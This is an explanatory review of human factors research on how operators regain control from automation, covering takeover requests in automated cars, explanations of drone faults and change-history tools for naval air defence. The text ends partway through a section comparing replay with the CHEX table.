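# How explanations from automation help people take back control, and when they mislead

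## What it means to leave the control loop and return to it

Automation does much of the moment-to-moment work of driving cars, flying aircraft and running chemical plants, and AI agents now carry out long stretches of software work. In most of these systems, a human operator, such as a driver, pilot, control-room worker or user of an AI agent, remains responsible and has to take back control when the machine fails or a situation exceeds its limits. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined these returns of control since the 1970s. Part of their work concerns explanatory information, meaning anything the machine supplies beyond a bare alarm, such as the reason for the handover, a list of what it changed or a probable cause of the fault. Good explanatory information can help an operator find out sooner what is going on, but a wrong diagnosis can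 send them looking for a fault that does not exist.

Even in plants that people ran by hand, taking over control took preparation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If the controller of a reactor in an automated plant drops out while the temperature is climbing, the operator has no time to prepare this way. She must find out what is happening, why, what the controller has already done about it and what she has to do now.

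The answers to these questions depend on each other. If the controller had already opened the cooling valve all the way, opening it can no longer help, and the normal temperature ten minutes earlier didn't mean the system was working properly. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide this kind of failure by counteracting each deviation, so that the trend isn't apparent until it is beyond control.

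At this point the operator lacks situation awareness. The usual definition, which the engineer Mica Endsley gave in 1995, has three levels. The first is perceiving the relevant elements, here the temperature, the valve position and the flow of coolant. The second is comprehending what they mean together, in this case that the cooling is already at full capacity. The third is projecting what comes next, such as how many minutes remain before the vessel reaches its limit. Each level depends on the one before it, but perception alone does not produce the other two, so an operator can read every gauge correctly without knowing what is wrong. Bainbridge had earlier described much the same thing as working storage. She wrote that an operator in control remembers the results of earlier predictions and decisions about the process, which are far more useful than raw readings and take time to build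 up.

### In, on and out of the loop

The term "loop" probably comes from control engineering, where a controller senses the state of a system, acts to bring it closer to a goal, then senses the result and acts again. Driving consists of several nested loops. Steering and speed control operate over milliseconds to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and navigation over minutes to hours.

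Researchers on automated driving used "out of the loop" loosely. Some meant a driver who had given up the wheel and pedals, others a driver who had stopped watching the road. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, tried to settle the matter. They were a working group from universities, carmakers and public bodies in Europe, North America and Japan, and they found fundamental differences even among themselves about what the loop was. Their definitions rest on two conditions, physical control of the vehicle and monitoring of the driving situation:

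- A driver is *in the loop* when she physically controls the vehicle and monitors the situation.
- She is *on the loop* when she does not physically control the vehicle but does monitor the situation.
- She is *out of the loop* when she does not monitor the situation, whether or not she physically controls the vehicle.

On this account, a driver whose mind is elsewhere is out of the loop even if both her hands are on the wheel. To monitor, she must not only look but also understand how the situation will develop, including the traffic and the state and actions of the automation. Merat and colleagues treat the three conditions as regions of a continuum. For example, a system that steers but keeps pushing back through the wheel leaves the driver partly in the steering loop. They also allow that an experienced driver on a familiar road may stay in the loop more or less automatically, without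 constant conscious effort.

Being out of the loop is harder to measure than to define. Merat and colleagues suggest that drivers can be assumed to be out of the loop if they respond worse to an impending collision than they do in manual driving, for instance by braking later. If that is the only measure, it is circular to say that a driver braked late *because* she was out of the loop. The group also wants a separate measure of monitoring, for which most studies use eye movements. This avoids the circularity only to the extent that gaze indicates understanding, which it does imperfectly. Bainbridge mentions the old practice of making operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, and remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

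When an operator takes back control, the important difference is whether she was on the loop or out of it. An operator on the loop still has much of her awareness, while one who is out of the loop has to rebuild it first, and in a car she may have only seconds. Some designs deliberately put the driver out of the loop. If a carmaker asks her only to respond to a takeover request, a signal that she must resume control, she is allowed to stop monitoring until it comes.

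### Why automation prepares people badly for its own failures

Bainbridge's short paper contains more argument than data, but the argument has held up well. She begins with designers who think people are unreliable, and so automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it doesn't work properly. She claims that only someone already in control of the process could do this work properly.

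Operators cannot be relied on to watch an automated system. Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Checking the computer's decisions is even harder. A computer can weigh more variables than a person can, and faster, so no operator can verify in real time that it is following its rules. If the designers chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

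Taking over requires skill, which decays without use. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that a good operator who has spent a long time monitoring may come to perform like an inexperienced one. When the readings swing, she cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or she misjudged her last action. Her knowledge of the process also declines, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching does not replace that practice. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so the operator has lost skill and has a heavier workload just when she needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

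Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person. She also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

Bainbridge's argument has limits, some of which she noted herself. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down, and nobody needs to take over. Where a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, even an operator with perfect awareness is too slow, and only a reliable automatic response will do. The hard cases fall between these two, such as an aircraft in flight, which nobody can simply switch off but which may leave the crew time to think. Explanatory information can help most in these cases. Bainbridge wanted automatic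 systems to fail obviously, and explanatory information helps least when they fail silently, with no warning or takeover request, because the operator does not know to look for an explanation.

### What early experiments found

Around the time of her paper, laboratory evidence began to appear on return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do a task by hand after a period of automation. Merat and colleagues cite work by Wickens and Kessel from 1979 and 1981 on control dynamics, the way a system responds to its controls. People outside the manual control loop detected changes in the dynamics more slowly than people who had stayed in it, and recovered less well.

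Endsley and Kiris (1995) linked this kind of delay to situation awareness. Their participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using stored expertise. The experimenters varied the participants' share of the decision, from deciding unaided, through approving or vetoing the program's choice, to leaving the choice entirely to the program. When the expert system failed and participants had to decide alone, they took longer if they had been working with automation, and slower decisions went with lower situation awareness. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

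Such a loss could have several causes, including complacency, poor vigilance and a change in the feedback people receive. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who has to choose a route thinks about the alternatives, while someone watching a program choose can think much less. This explanation is plausible, but a link between low awareness and slow decisions does not by itself show that low awareness slowed the decisions.

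People may not recover well from an automation failure just because they kept making the decisions. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) describe an experiment with thirty participants. They split the work into four functions (monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) and assigned each to the person, the computer or both. Automating implementation helped performance most while everything worked. When the automation failed, people recovered worse if it had taken over implementation from them.

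An earlier paper, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), describes the set-up of what appears to be the same experiment. University students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for any that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. The experiment used ten levels of automation, from manual control to full automation, each combining human and computer work differently. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped three times at random, and the student had to work manually for one minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked the student questions about its state.

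Recovery was worst after two of the ten levels. In "batch processing" the person chose a series of targets in advance and the computer worked through them. In "automated decision making" the person and the computer both generated options, and the computer chose one and carried it out. According to Kaber and Endsley, both levels let people queue up targets ahead of time. The students were thinking about future targets and missed what was happening in the present, including that the computer had stopped.

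Students' answers to the freeze questions unexpectedly showed that they understood the task better at the levels where they did not have to select the strategy alone, including full automation. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the lighter load, which left more time to take in the display. With automated decision making, students had a better grasp of priorities and of what remained to do, but they recovered more slowly when the computer dropped out. Lost skill can hardly explain the slow recovery, because ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to eliminate boxes. The two findings do not contradict each other, since the freeze questions came in separate trials and did not ask whether the automation was still working. But they do tell against treating situation awareness as a single quantity that automation lowers and a good display raises, because a person can know the task well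 and still be looking in the wrong place when the machine stops.

It is unclear how far this carries over to a refinery or a cockpit. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the existing data on levels of automation suit design decisions in complex workplaces, and whether the framework predicts performance well enough to justify its influence. Their criticism weakens the case for the ten-level scheme as a design tool more than it weakens the narrower finding about implementation, which agrees with what Wickens and Kessel had found using other methods.

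### What information can restore, and what it cannot

"Out of the loop" covers several losses that need different remedies. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" for the loss of both situation awareness and manual skill. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, instead distinguish keeping track of the present state of the system and its automation from understanding how the automation works, which complexity and poor mental models can prevent. Combining the two sources gives three losses: awareness of the present state, understanding of the automation, and practised skill.

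A driver whose car is drifting towards the verge may lack awareness of the drift. If she has noticed it, she may still lack understanding and wait for the car to correct itself, not knowing that the steering function stops working when the lane markings end. Even if she knows both things, she may turn the wheel too hard because she lacks practice.

Explanatory information can help with awareness and understanding at the moment of takeover. It can alert the driver to the drift and give her the one fact she needs about the steering function, though hardly a full account of how the function works. It cannot give her a feel for the steering or the mental skill of finding a fault, both of which grow with practice. Bainbridge observed that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and in a less integrated way than those who can generate the sequence of actions themselves, and that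 following advice gives them no practice in thinking for themselves. To address lost skill, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time in a simulator.

Designers can supply several kinds of explanatory information. Bainbridge took from Thompson (1981) a list of four types of computer advice, on underlying causes, relative importance, available actions and how to carry them out. A wider list has to include what the automation can report about itself:

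| Kind of information | Question it answers for the operator | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the handover | Why must I take over? | The lane markings have ended |
| Record of changes | What happened, and what did the automation do, while I was away? | Cooling valve opened from 40% to 100% over 20 minutes |
| Diagnosis | What is the probable cause? | Coolant pump failing |
| Recommended action | What should I do now? | Start the standby pump |
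| State and intention | What is the automation doing, and what will it do next? | Holding altitude; descent begins in two minutes |
| Confidence | How far can I rely on this output? | Diagnosis uncertain: two sensors disagree |

The kinds differ in how much thinking they leave to the operator. A record of changes gives her evidence to interpret. A diagnosis interprets it for her, and a recommended action also proposes what to do. Researchers call this a rising degree of automation, meaning that the machine does more of the work across four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. According to Manzey and colleagues, the common assumption was that performance improves and workload falls as the degree rises, and that a medium degree keeps people enough in the loop to cope with a breakdown. Few studies had tested this systematically by 2012, and their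 results were mixed.

When automation interprets the evidence, operators may also follow its output instead of fully examining the evidence themselves, a tendency called automation bias. If they act on an automated diagnosis or recommendation that is wrong, they make a commission error. Operators who have just returned to the loop are especially vulnerable to both, because they have the greatest need for a diagnosis and the least knowledge of their own to check it against. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid worsened the whole system's performance because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer on top of their other work.

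## Explaining a takeover request when there are only seconds to act

A driver who gets a takeover request needs an explanation as much as any other operator taking back control, but has less time than most to take it in. This problem arises in conditionally automated driving, where the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself within certain limits and the driver may read or play a game until the request comes. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical test at Delft University of Technology. A simulated car drives itself along a motorway at 100 km/h and issues the request when it is seven seconds, or a little under 200 metres, from a collision.

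When a driver has only seconds to take over, a good message might spare her part of the search for the problem. But listening to or reading any message takes time and attention she could spend looking around.

### From the alert to stable control

Suppose the car is approaching roadworks while the driver plays a game on a tablet. She notices a beep, puts the tablet down and looks up at the road. She puts her hands on the wheel and her feet on the pedals, and presses a button to confirm that she is driving. She still has to find out why the car can no longer drive itself, what else is about to happen and whether the next lane is free. Then she must decide whether to brake or change lanes, do it, and settle back into ordinary driving.

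Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, had to decide how long to give drivers in their own experiment. They took the first three times in the table from earlier research. The last comes from an experiment by Merat and others, which they also cite.

| What the driver has done | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
| Put hands and feet on the controls and pressed the button | 7–8 s |
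| Glanced at the mirror and instruments for the first time | 12–15 s |
| Regained stable control of the car | about 40 s |

The first three rows give times that should be enough for a driver, so they are well above the averages in published studies. Those averages are usually for takeover time, which is the time between the request and the driver's first action on the controls. Wiehr and colleagues cite Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers, in which, on average, drivers had 6.37 seconds to respond and reacted after 2.96 seconds. A newer systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), gives a similar average of 2.72 seconds.

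A safe time budget, the time between the request and the moment by which the driver must act, has to suit slow drivers as well as average ones. In the newer review, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Eriksson and Stanton also ran a simulator experiment with no urgent events, in which 26 drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Carmakers' figures are also hard to use. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) point out that there is no standard way to record takeover time. The manufacturers' averages they cite are about three seconds at most, but the longest single times reach 21 seconds.

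Part of this spread comes from urgency. Wiehr and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 129 studies in which drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, and later when they had been busy with a tablet or something similar. The kind of hazard also matters. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), drivers in a simulator took over for either a pedestrian or a crash scene. Some had no other task, while others were holding a conversation or keeping items in memory. Their manoeuvres were longer and more variable for pedestrians than for crash scenes. The secondary tasks had smaller effects on how they controlled the car.

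Drivers can therefore hurry when they have to. Gold and others, whose experiment Wiehr and colleagues also describe, gave drivers either five or seven seconds to take over. Those with five seconds reacted and decided faster but drove worse, so a short takeover time is poor evidence of a good takeover.

### Hands return before understanding does

In one simulator experiment, fifty people played a tablet game while the car drove itself. Each takeover request came as the car approached a latent hazard, which is a scene with early signs of danger, such as a parked van that might hide a child. Drivers who had four seconds before they had to steer looked at 29% of the latent hazards, and those who had six seconds looked at 47%. In another experiment, drivers needed at least eight seconds' warning to anticipate hazards as well as people who had been driving all along.

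Drivers take about three seconds on average to react to a takeover request, so a driver can easily have her hands on the wheel before she has noticed most of the hazards around her. The hazard figures may even overstate what she has noticed, because they count glances, and a driver can look at a hazard without noticing it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) describes drivers who pull out in front of motorcycles in plain view, an error so common that traffic researchers call it "looked but failed to see".

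Greater situation awareness seems to speed up the earliest part of a takeover. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with higher awareness were quicker to move their eyes and to press the switch that changes the driving mode. But awareness added little to predictions of takeover time once the researchers had accounted for spare capacity, which is a driver's own sense of how far she can cope with the demands on her. This complicates any test of explanations, because an explanation could improve a driver's understanding without making her quicker, or could make her slower because she looks before she acts. A researcher who recorded only takeover time would conclude that the explanation had failed in the first case and done harm in the second.

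The rules for cars already on sale still have to set a time limit. The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports that with automated lane-keeping systems, the first approved kind of self-driving system, the person at the wheel must take over within ten seconds of a request. According to the table above, a driver who uses the full ten seconds should have her hands and feet in place but may not have looked in a mirror.

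The department had 97 people take over driving in simulators, at roadworks or as congestion cleared, after activities such as reading a magazine or playing Tetris. They had up to thirty seconds to take over and did not know about the ten-second rule. Many took over quickly, but some needed more than ten seconds, sometimes because of something as minor as putting the lid back on a pen. People who had been using a phone often took over quickly but kept using it while driving.

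Few drivers checked their mirrors after the request. They looked at the road and the speedometer, and some looked at the car's display for information. The Department for Transport thought drivers may not have known where to find what they needed, and suggested displays with clearer, more specific details about the request. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it, because every driver got the same beep and visual alert. The instruction to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so" may also have left drivers unsure what a good takeover involves.

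### A fourteen-second explanation in a fifteen-second window

More detail takes longer to convey. Wiehr and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the benefit of more time from the benefit of more information. Their 23 drivers, all in their twenties, played the number game 2048 on a tablet while a simulated car took them towards a construction zone. Another vehicle always made the approach harder, for instance by braking suddenly or weaving between lanes. Each driver met four kinds of handover:

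- *Beep only*: a beep 15 seconds before the construction zone.
- *Explanation*: the same beep, with a spoken explanation directly after it.
- *Advance notice*: a spoken warning 30 seconds before the zone that a request would come in 15 seconds, and then the beep.
- *Advance notice with explanation*: the warning and the explanation from 30 seconds before the zone, and then the beep.

The sample explanation in their paper begins, "Be alert to the erratic red car ahead with three lane changes". It adds that the lane changes happened in the last ten seconds and that the red car's driver may be ill or drunk, then ends with an instruction to take over before the construction zone. In English it is 35 words long, which takes 14 seconds to say at a comfortable pace of 150 words a minute.

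If the explanation starts with the beep, it ends one second before the car reaches the zone. The driver must put away her game, find the wheel and deal with the red car while the explanation is still playing, and the instruction to take over comes last. Starting the explanation 15 seconds earlier lets it finish just before the beep, so she can use all the time after the beep for driving.

The experiment ran in German and the wording varied with the scenario, so this calculation is only an illustration. A faster voice would help somewhat. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic speech for people supervising a drone, and its 12-word sample sentence lasted 3.2 seconds. At that pace, the 35 words would still take more than nine of the 15 seconds.

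Even 15 extra seconds may be too short for both the general warning and the explanation. The warning has 15 words in English, which adds six seconds at the slower pace. Played one after the other, the two messages would last 20 seconds and run past the beep. The drivers' ratings are consistent with this. On a 20-point scale, they rated time pressure at 6.57 with the beep alone and 2.48 with the advance notice. When the explanation accompanied the advance notice, the rating was 5.35, about the same as when the explanation began at the beep (5.53). Eight drivers complained that the combined version took too long or gave too much information.

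The drivers still liked advance notice with an explanation. Thirteen of the 23 ranked it first, while nobody ranked the beep alone first and 16 ranked it last. But the average rank of advance notice with an explanation (1.70) did not differ reliably from that of advance notice alone (1.87). Drivers also did not reliably prefer an explanation that began at the beep to the beep alone. They mainly valued the extra time. One driver preferred advance notice alone because it let them form their own idea of the situation. Another understood from the beep that it was time to take over, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me".

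Wiehr and colleagues did not report how fast or how well anyone took over. They relied on rankings, interviews and questionnaires about workload and trust. The questionnaires showed no clear differences except in time pressure. They had planned for 48 participants before the pandemic closed their university. The experiment is good evidence of what young drivers prefer and gives a plausible account of why, but it cannot show that any of the four versions is safer.

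### When the driver hears it, and how

Other experiments did record what drivers do when an explanation arrives with the request. Walch and others added a fog alert to a takeover request in a driving simulator. Colley and colleagues report that drivers found this more comfortable but took longer to take over. Gundappa and colleagues add that drivers in this experiment could respond correctly without understanding the situation. In such a test, an explanation can only delay the response. To show a benefit, the test would need a situation in which the obvious response is wrong.

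Long auditory warnings can also delay the driver's response. Colley and colleagues describe an experiment by Kutchek and Jeon in which a few participants waited for the warning to finish before they took control, and crashed the simulated car as a result. People are used to letting a speaker finish, so putting the instruction to take over at the end of a long message, as in the red car example, encourages them to wait.

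Drivers respond better when they are alerted before the takeover request. When van der Heiden and others gave an audible alert 20 seconds before the request, drivers braked faster and their heart rates were less elevated, according to Gundappa and colleagues. Colley and colleagues cite work by Köhn and others, who interrupted drivers' other activity every 30 seconds to show them the road ahead on the same screen. The drivers' reactions improved and they felt more aware of the situation, but their mental load also rose.

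A car can give early notice only of problems it can predict, such as roadworks, which are or could be mapped. Wiehr and colleagues concede that a car cannot predict thirty seconds ahead that someone nearby will run a red light, and they suggest that vehicles might warn each other about erratic drivers. The takeovers that leave time for an explanation are therefore mostly ones that a careful design could have scheduled anyway. In a sudden takeover, the driver gets a few seconds and a message of a few words.

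Combining sound and vision is better supported for bare alerts than for explanations. Gundappa and colleagues report that Naujoks and others found drivers reacted faster and stayed in lane better when a tone was added to flashing icons. A driver looking at a tablet can hear a tone but may miss an icon. She can hear speech too, but only one word at a time and in an order the designer has fixed. Colley and colleagues cite an experiment with sounds that seemed to come from the position of a nearby vehicle, such as one overtaking. The sounds raised drivers' awareness but confused them in complex situations.

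Another way to save time is to say little unless the driver asks for more. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested this with 30 drivers in a simulator, where a humanoid robot spoke to them. In one drive, the robot said what was happening and why all at once. In the other, it said only what was happening, and the driver could say "more information" up to twice for each event. Drivers thought the on-demand version responded faster and felt more natural, but takeover times did not differ between the two versions.

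This is weak evidence that the two designs are equally good. Everyone drove with the all-at-once version first, because the researchers wanted them to know what they could ask for, so practice may have hidden a difference. Taylor and colleagues also started timing only after the robot had finished asking the driver to take over, so the result excludes the time the request took. And people rarely used the option to ask, with nine of the 30 never asking for anything and only three asking about more than four events.

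Whether the information was true made a bigger difference than how much the robot explained. For half of the drivers, one in three pieces of information about an event was false. These drivers took 2.45 seconds on average to take over, compared with 1.54 seconds for those who heard only accurate information. At motorway speed, a car travels about thirty metres in that extra time. Taylor and colleagues measured this in a simulator where the car avoided the obstacle even if the driver ignored the request, so the drivers risked nothing by hesitating.

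The remaining option is to explain the request after the takeover, when time is no longer short. Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) tested this approach, which Gundappa and colleagues class as post hoc explanation. Forty drivers went through three takeovers in a simulator, some with a more obvious cause than others. Half of them learned the reason for each request afterwards. They felt more strongly than the other half that they had understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers.

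Körber and his co-authors concluded that explaining the takeovers had no overall effect on drivers' trust in the car or acceptance of it. Acceptance was high in both groups before and after the drive. Trust stayed level in the group without explanations, but fell in the group with them after a takeover for roadwork. An explanation given afterwards can make drivers safer only if it helps them take over better the next time, which the researchers did not set out to measure. It might well help, since a driver who knows that her car can't handle roadworks can start watching the road when she sees the first sign.

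### What drivers like and what they notice

Colley and colleagues came closest to testing whether the content of a takeover request improves situation awareness. They reviewed a decade of publications and found 32 papers with suitable displays, but almost nothing that related what those displays showed to what drivers then knew. So they made eight displays of their own and showed them to 225 people online.

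Each person watched a one-minute video of an automated drive towards a construction site, with a takeover request 11 seconds before the end. The simplest display showed only the request and a countdown. Others added the reason, or details such as the distance and the speed limit, and the most detailed ones highlighted objects in the scene. Half of the displays also used a voice. A ninth group saw the same drive with no request, as in a silent failure.

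The displays made people feel better informed. When people rated their own situation awareness on a questionnaire, the group with the most detailed silent display averaged 22.48, against 16.04 for the group without a request. Some of the displays also made people more confident that they could have taken over and steered through the construction site.

Colley and colleagues then asked participants how many people were at the site, what the speed limit was, whether the car had overtaken a truck and what colour the vehicle ahead was. On average, participants answered 1.45 of the four questions correctly. The group without any request scored 1.72. The eight groups with displays scored between 1.12 and 1.84, but none did reliably better than the group without a request, and adding a voice did not help.

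The groups did differ on one question, which was about the speed limit. Only two of 25 people knew the limit when a silent display had given the reason for the request but not the limit, compared with 16 of 25 when a silent display included it. It seems that people took in the particular fact on the display, and that knowing the reason did little to make them notice other things. A designer who wants drivers to know something should therefore include it in the message.

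Explanations might still improve awareness in a real takeover. Colley and colleagues had told participants to follow the whole journey attentively, so they were already watching the road when the request came and had less to catch up on than a driver looking at a tablet. They also could not steer or brake, and two of the four questions, about the truck and the colour of the car ahead, covered details that a driver can safely forget. The experiment does show that people can become more confident in their awareness without knowing more about the scene. This matters for any study that asks drivers how well a message worked, and it matters for safety because a driver who wrongly thinks she has understood may stop looking too soon.

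### Reasons, hazards and manoeuvres

A takeover request can explain why the car is handing back control, point out a hazard, such as a cyclist on the right, or name a manoeuvre, such as braking. A driver who knows only the reason may still not know where to look or what to do. Fog is a fair reason for a request, but the driver can already see it through the windscreen, and a message that mentions only fog doesn't warn her that a lorry has stopped ahead.

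Giving the reason for a takeover request helps most when the scene suggests the wrong action. Gundappa and colleagues give the example of a drone struggling in strong wind at high altitude, with a mountain ahead. An operator who sees only the camera image would probably fly the drone higher to clear the mountain, into even stronger wind. If she knows that wind and altitude are the problem, she can bring it down instead.

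An online study tested explanations of takeover requests on 400 people, who did not need any experience with drones. Everyone watched ten videos in which a drone got into difficulty and a beep sounded. For the next ten seconds, one group studied the display unaided, a second saw the relevant icons light up, and a third saw the icons light up while a voice stated the problem. Two more groups got variations of the spoken version. Participants then had seven seconds to pick one of six actions, such as descending or landing immediately.

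People chose correctly 49% of the time with the beep alone, 51% when the icons also lit up, and 57% with the voice added. The average decision time was around three seconds in each of these groups. Fragments such as "Strong wind! High altitude!" took about a second less to speak than a full sentence, but people who heard them decided no sooner. They also chose slightly less accurately, though the difference in accuracy could be chance.

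The improvement is modest, and the analysis makes it look larger. After seeing the results, the researchers set aside seven of their 20 scenarios and tested for statistical significance only on the other 13, where correct choices rose from 49% to 68%. They wanted to know whether the messages drew attention to the problem, and in the seven excluded scenarios people could notice the problem and still choose wrongly. But operators have to choose correctly, not just notice the problem, so the difference across all 20 scenarios is the better guide to what such messages would achieve.

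In five of the discarded scenarios, the drone had a damaged camera or propeller, an obstacle in its path, and an unsuitable landing spot below. Many people chose to land anyway. An icon showed that landing was impossible, but it did not light up and the spoken message did not mention it, because this had not caused the request. The explanation was true, but people who acted on it could end up worse off than if they had heard only a beep. Gundappa and colleagues suggest also highlighting the icons that are relevant to the available actions. Some participants wanted the message to hint at the solution as well.

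Some evidence from driving supports doing that. Gundappa and colleagues cite an experiment by Sadeghian Borojeni and others, in which drivers who got early sounds and images about a suitable manoeuvre responded faster and kept a longer time to collision with obstacles. These are measures of driving, unlike the rankings and ratings. Sester, Vollrath and Cheng (2021), in *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication*, propose a similar system, which would direct the driver's gaze to the objects that matter and indicate what to do about them. For example, if there were an obstacle 100 metres ahead and dense traffic in the adjacent lanes, it would make clear that she has to slow down and stop. They present a concept without data, and leave open which objects a driver needs to know about and in what order.

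In a sudden takeover, it makes sense for the car to name the hazard and its location in a few words and give the reason later, unless the reason changes what the driver should do. Whether the car should also name the manoeuvre is harder to decide. Doing so spares the driver from working out what to do, which is the step that takes the most understanding, but she can then act before checking her mirrors. The car also issues a takeover request because it has reached a limit. If it cannot detect whether the next lane is free, "change lanes" is dangerous advice for someone who has had three seconds to look up.

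## Records of what changed while the operator was away

People who supervise plants, ships or drones often have more time than a driver to take back control, but they have usually missed more. A supervisor who returns after ten minutes may have time to look over the whole display before she acts, but she can still miss changes, because most displays show only the present state of the system and people are bad at noticing changes they did not see happen. Designers can add a record of changes, such as a list, a timeline or a replay. Most experiments on these records used simulated naval or drone missions. A good list helped a great deal when finding changes was people's only task, and much less when they had other work.

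### What the present state leaves out

Change blindness is the failure to notice visual changes. St. John and Smallman (2006) describe the usual experiment in *Getting Back Up to Speed*. People look at two pictures of a scene that differ in one prominent detail. If a blank screen comes between the pictures, even briefly, people need a lot of time and effort to find the difference. A sudden change normally produces a flicker or movement that draws the eye, but the blank screen hides this cue.

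An operator who is away for two minutes misses this signal too, and she cannot flip back to the earlier picture. Everything on the display has moved, so if she remembers an aircraft near the coast, she first has to work out which of several dozen similar symbols it is now. St. John and Smallman doubt that people store enough detail about a scene to compare it with a later one, since they mostly take in what they need at the time.

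A returning operator can infer some changes from the current display. For example, an aircraft just inside a boundary on the map has probably just crossed it. But an altitude reading of 5,000 feet doesn't show whether the aircraft has been there for an hour or dropped from 20,000 feet in the last minute.

People also overestimate how well they can spot changes. Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* describes an experiment in which people watched a simulated airspace for threatening changes. Those who had only an ordinary map correctly identified 34% of the critical changes, and their confidence ratings fell by 26% after they tried the task. An overconfident operator may see no reason to consult a record of changes.

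### How awareness comes back

Researchers call catching up "situation awareness recovery." In one pair of experiments, they looked for signs of it in people's eye movements and actions. Participants in the first experiment watched short videos of someone supervising a system, then answered questions about the situation, sometimes after an interruption. In the second, participants guided vehicles to targets themselves, and a visual search task elsewhere on the screen interrupted them.

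After an interruption, people looked at more objects and spent less time on each. They were slower to take their first action, a delay called the resumption lag, and were more likely to look again at things they had already seen. The researchers explained this with a theory of memory for goals, in which an intention fades while a person is doing something else. Extra scanning makes up for the fading, and seeing a familiar object revives the memory of what the person meant to do with it.

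Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, follow Gartenberg and others in treating brief glances as a sign that people are quickly taking in the scene. But they doubt that memory explains recovery when the scene keeps changing, and think people build a new picture of the situation instead. In their own air-defence simulation, the people who resumed fastest were the least likely to look first at the area where they had left off. They looked there first after 49% of interruptions, compared with 64% and 79% in two slower groups.

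A recovery aid that notes what the operator was doing helps her retrieve her plan, but the plan may be useless if the situation has changed. St. John and Smallman divide recovery from an interruption into preparing for it, recalling the task afterwards, finding what changed, and working out what the changes mean and how to respond. A record of changes mainly helps her find them, and she still has to work out what they mean.

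### How the CHEX table works

The best-known tool of this kind is CHEX, short for Change History Explicit, which Smallman and St. John developed for naval air defence. It has three parts:

- *Detectors* check the data on every aircraft against set conditions, such as a drop below 10,000 feet. Designers can choose the conditions by analysing the task and asking users what they care about.
- *A table* beside the map gets a new row for each change, with the time, the aircraft's number and a few words on what happened. The user can sort the rows, for instance by time or by aircraft.
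- *Links* connect the table to the map. If the user selects a row, the software circles the aircraft on the map and highlights every other row about it. She can also start from the aircraft and find its rows.

The links let the designer keep the details off the map until the user wants them. Smallman and St. John's first experiment compared the map alone with three versions of the table: a fixed chronological list, the same list with red circles around the changed aircraft on the map, and the full CHEX table. The fixed list improved performance, but people still had to search the map for each aircraft and piece together its changes. The circles added clutter but no further benefit, because they all looked the same and did not show what had changed.

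With 40 aircraft on the map, people identified changes 80% faster with CHEX than with the map alone, and 40% faster than with the list with circles. The full table was linked and sortable, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the links from the benefit of sorting.

### Why replay did worse

A replay of the missed period seems an even better way to catch up, because everyone knows how to watch one and operators can see the events themselves instead of searching for traces of them. St. John, Smallman and Manes compared replay with CHEX in another air-defence simulation in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005). Their 35 participants came from the general public, local universities and the researchers' own company.

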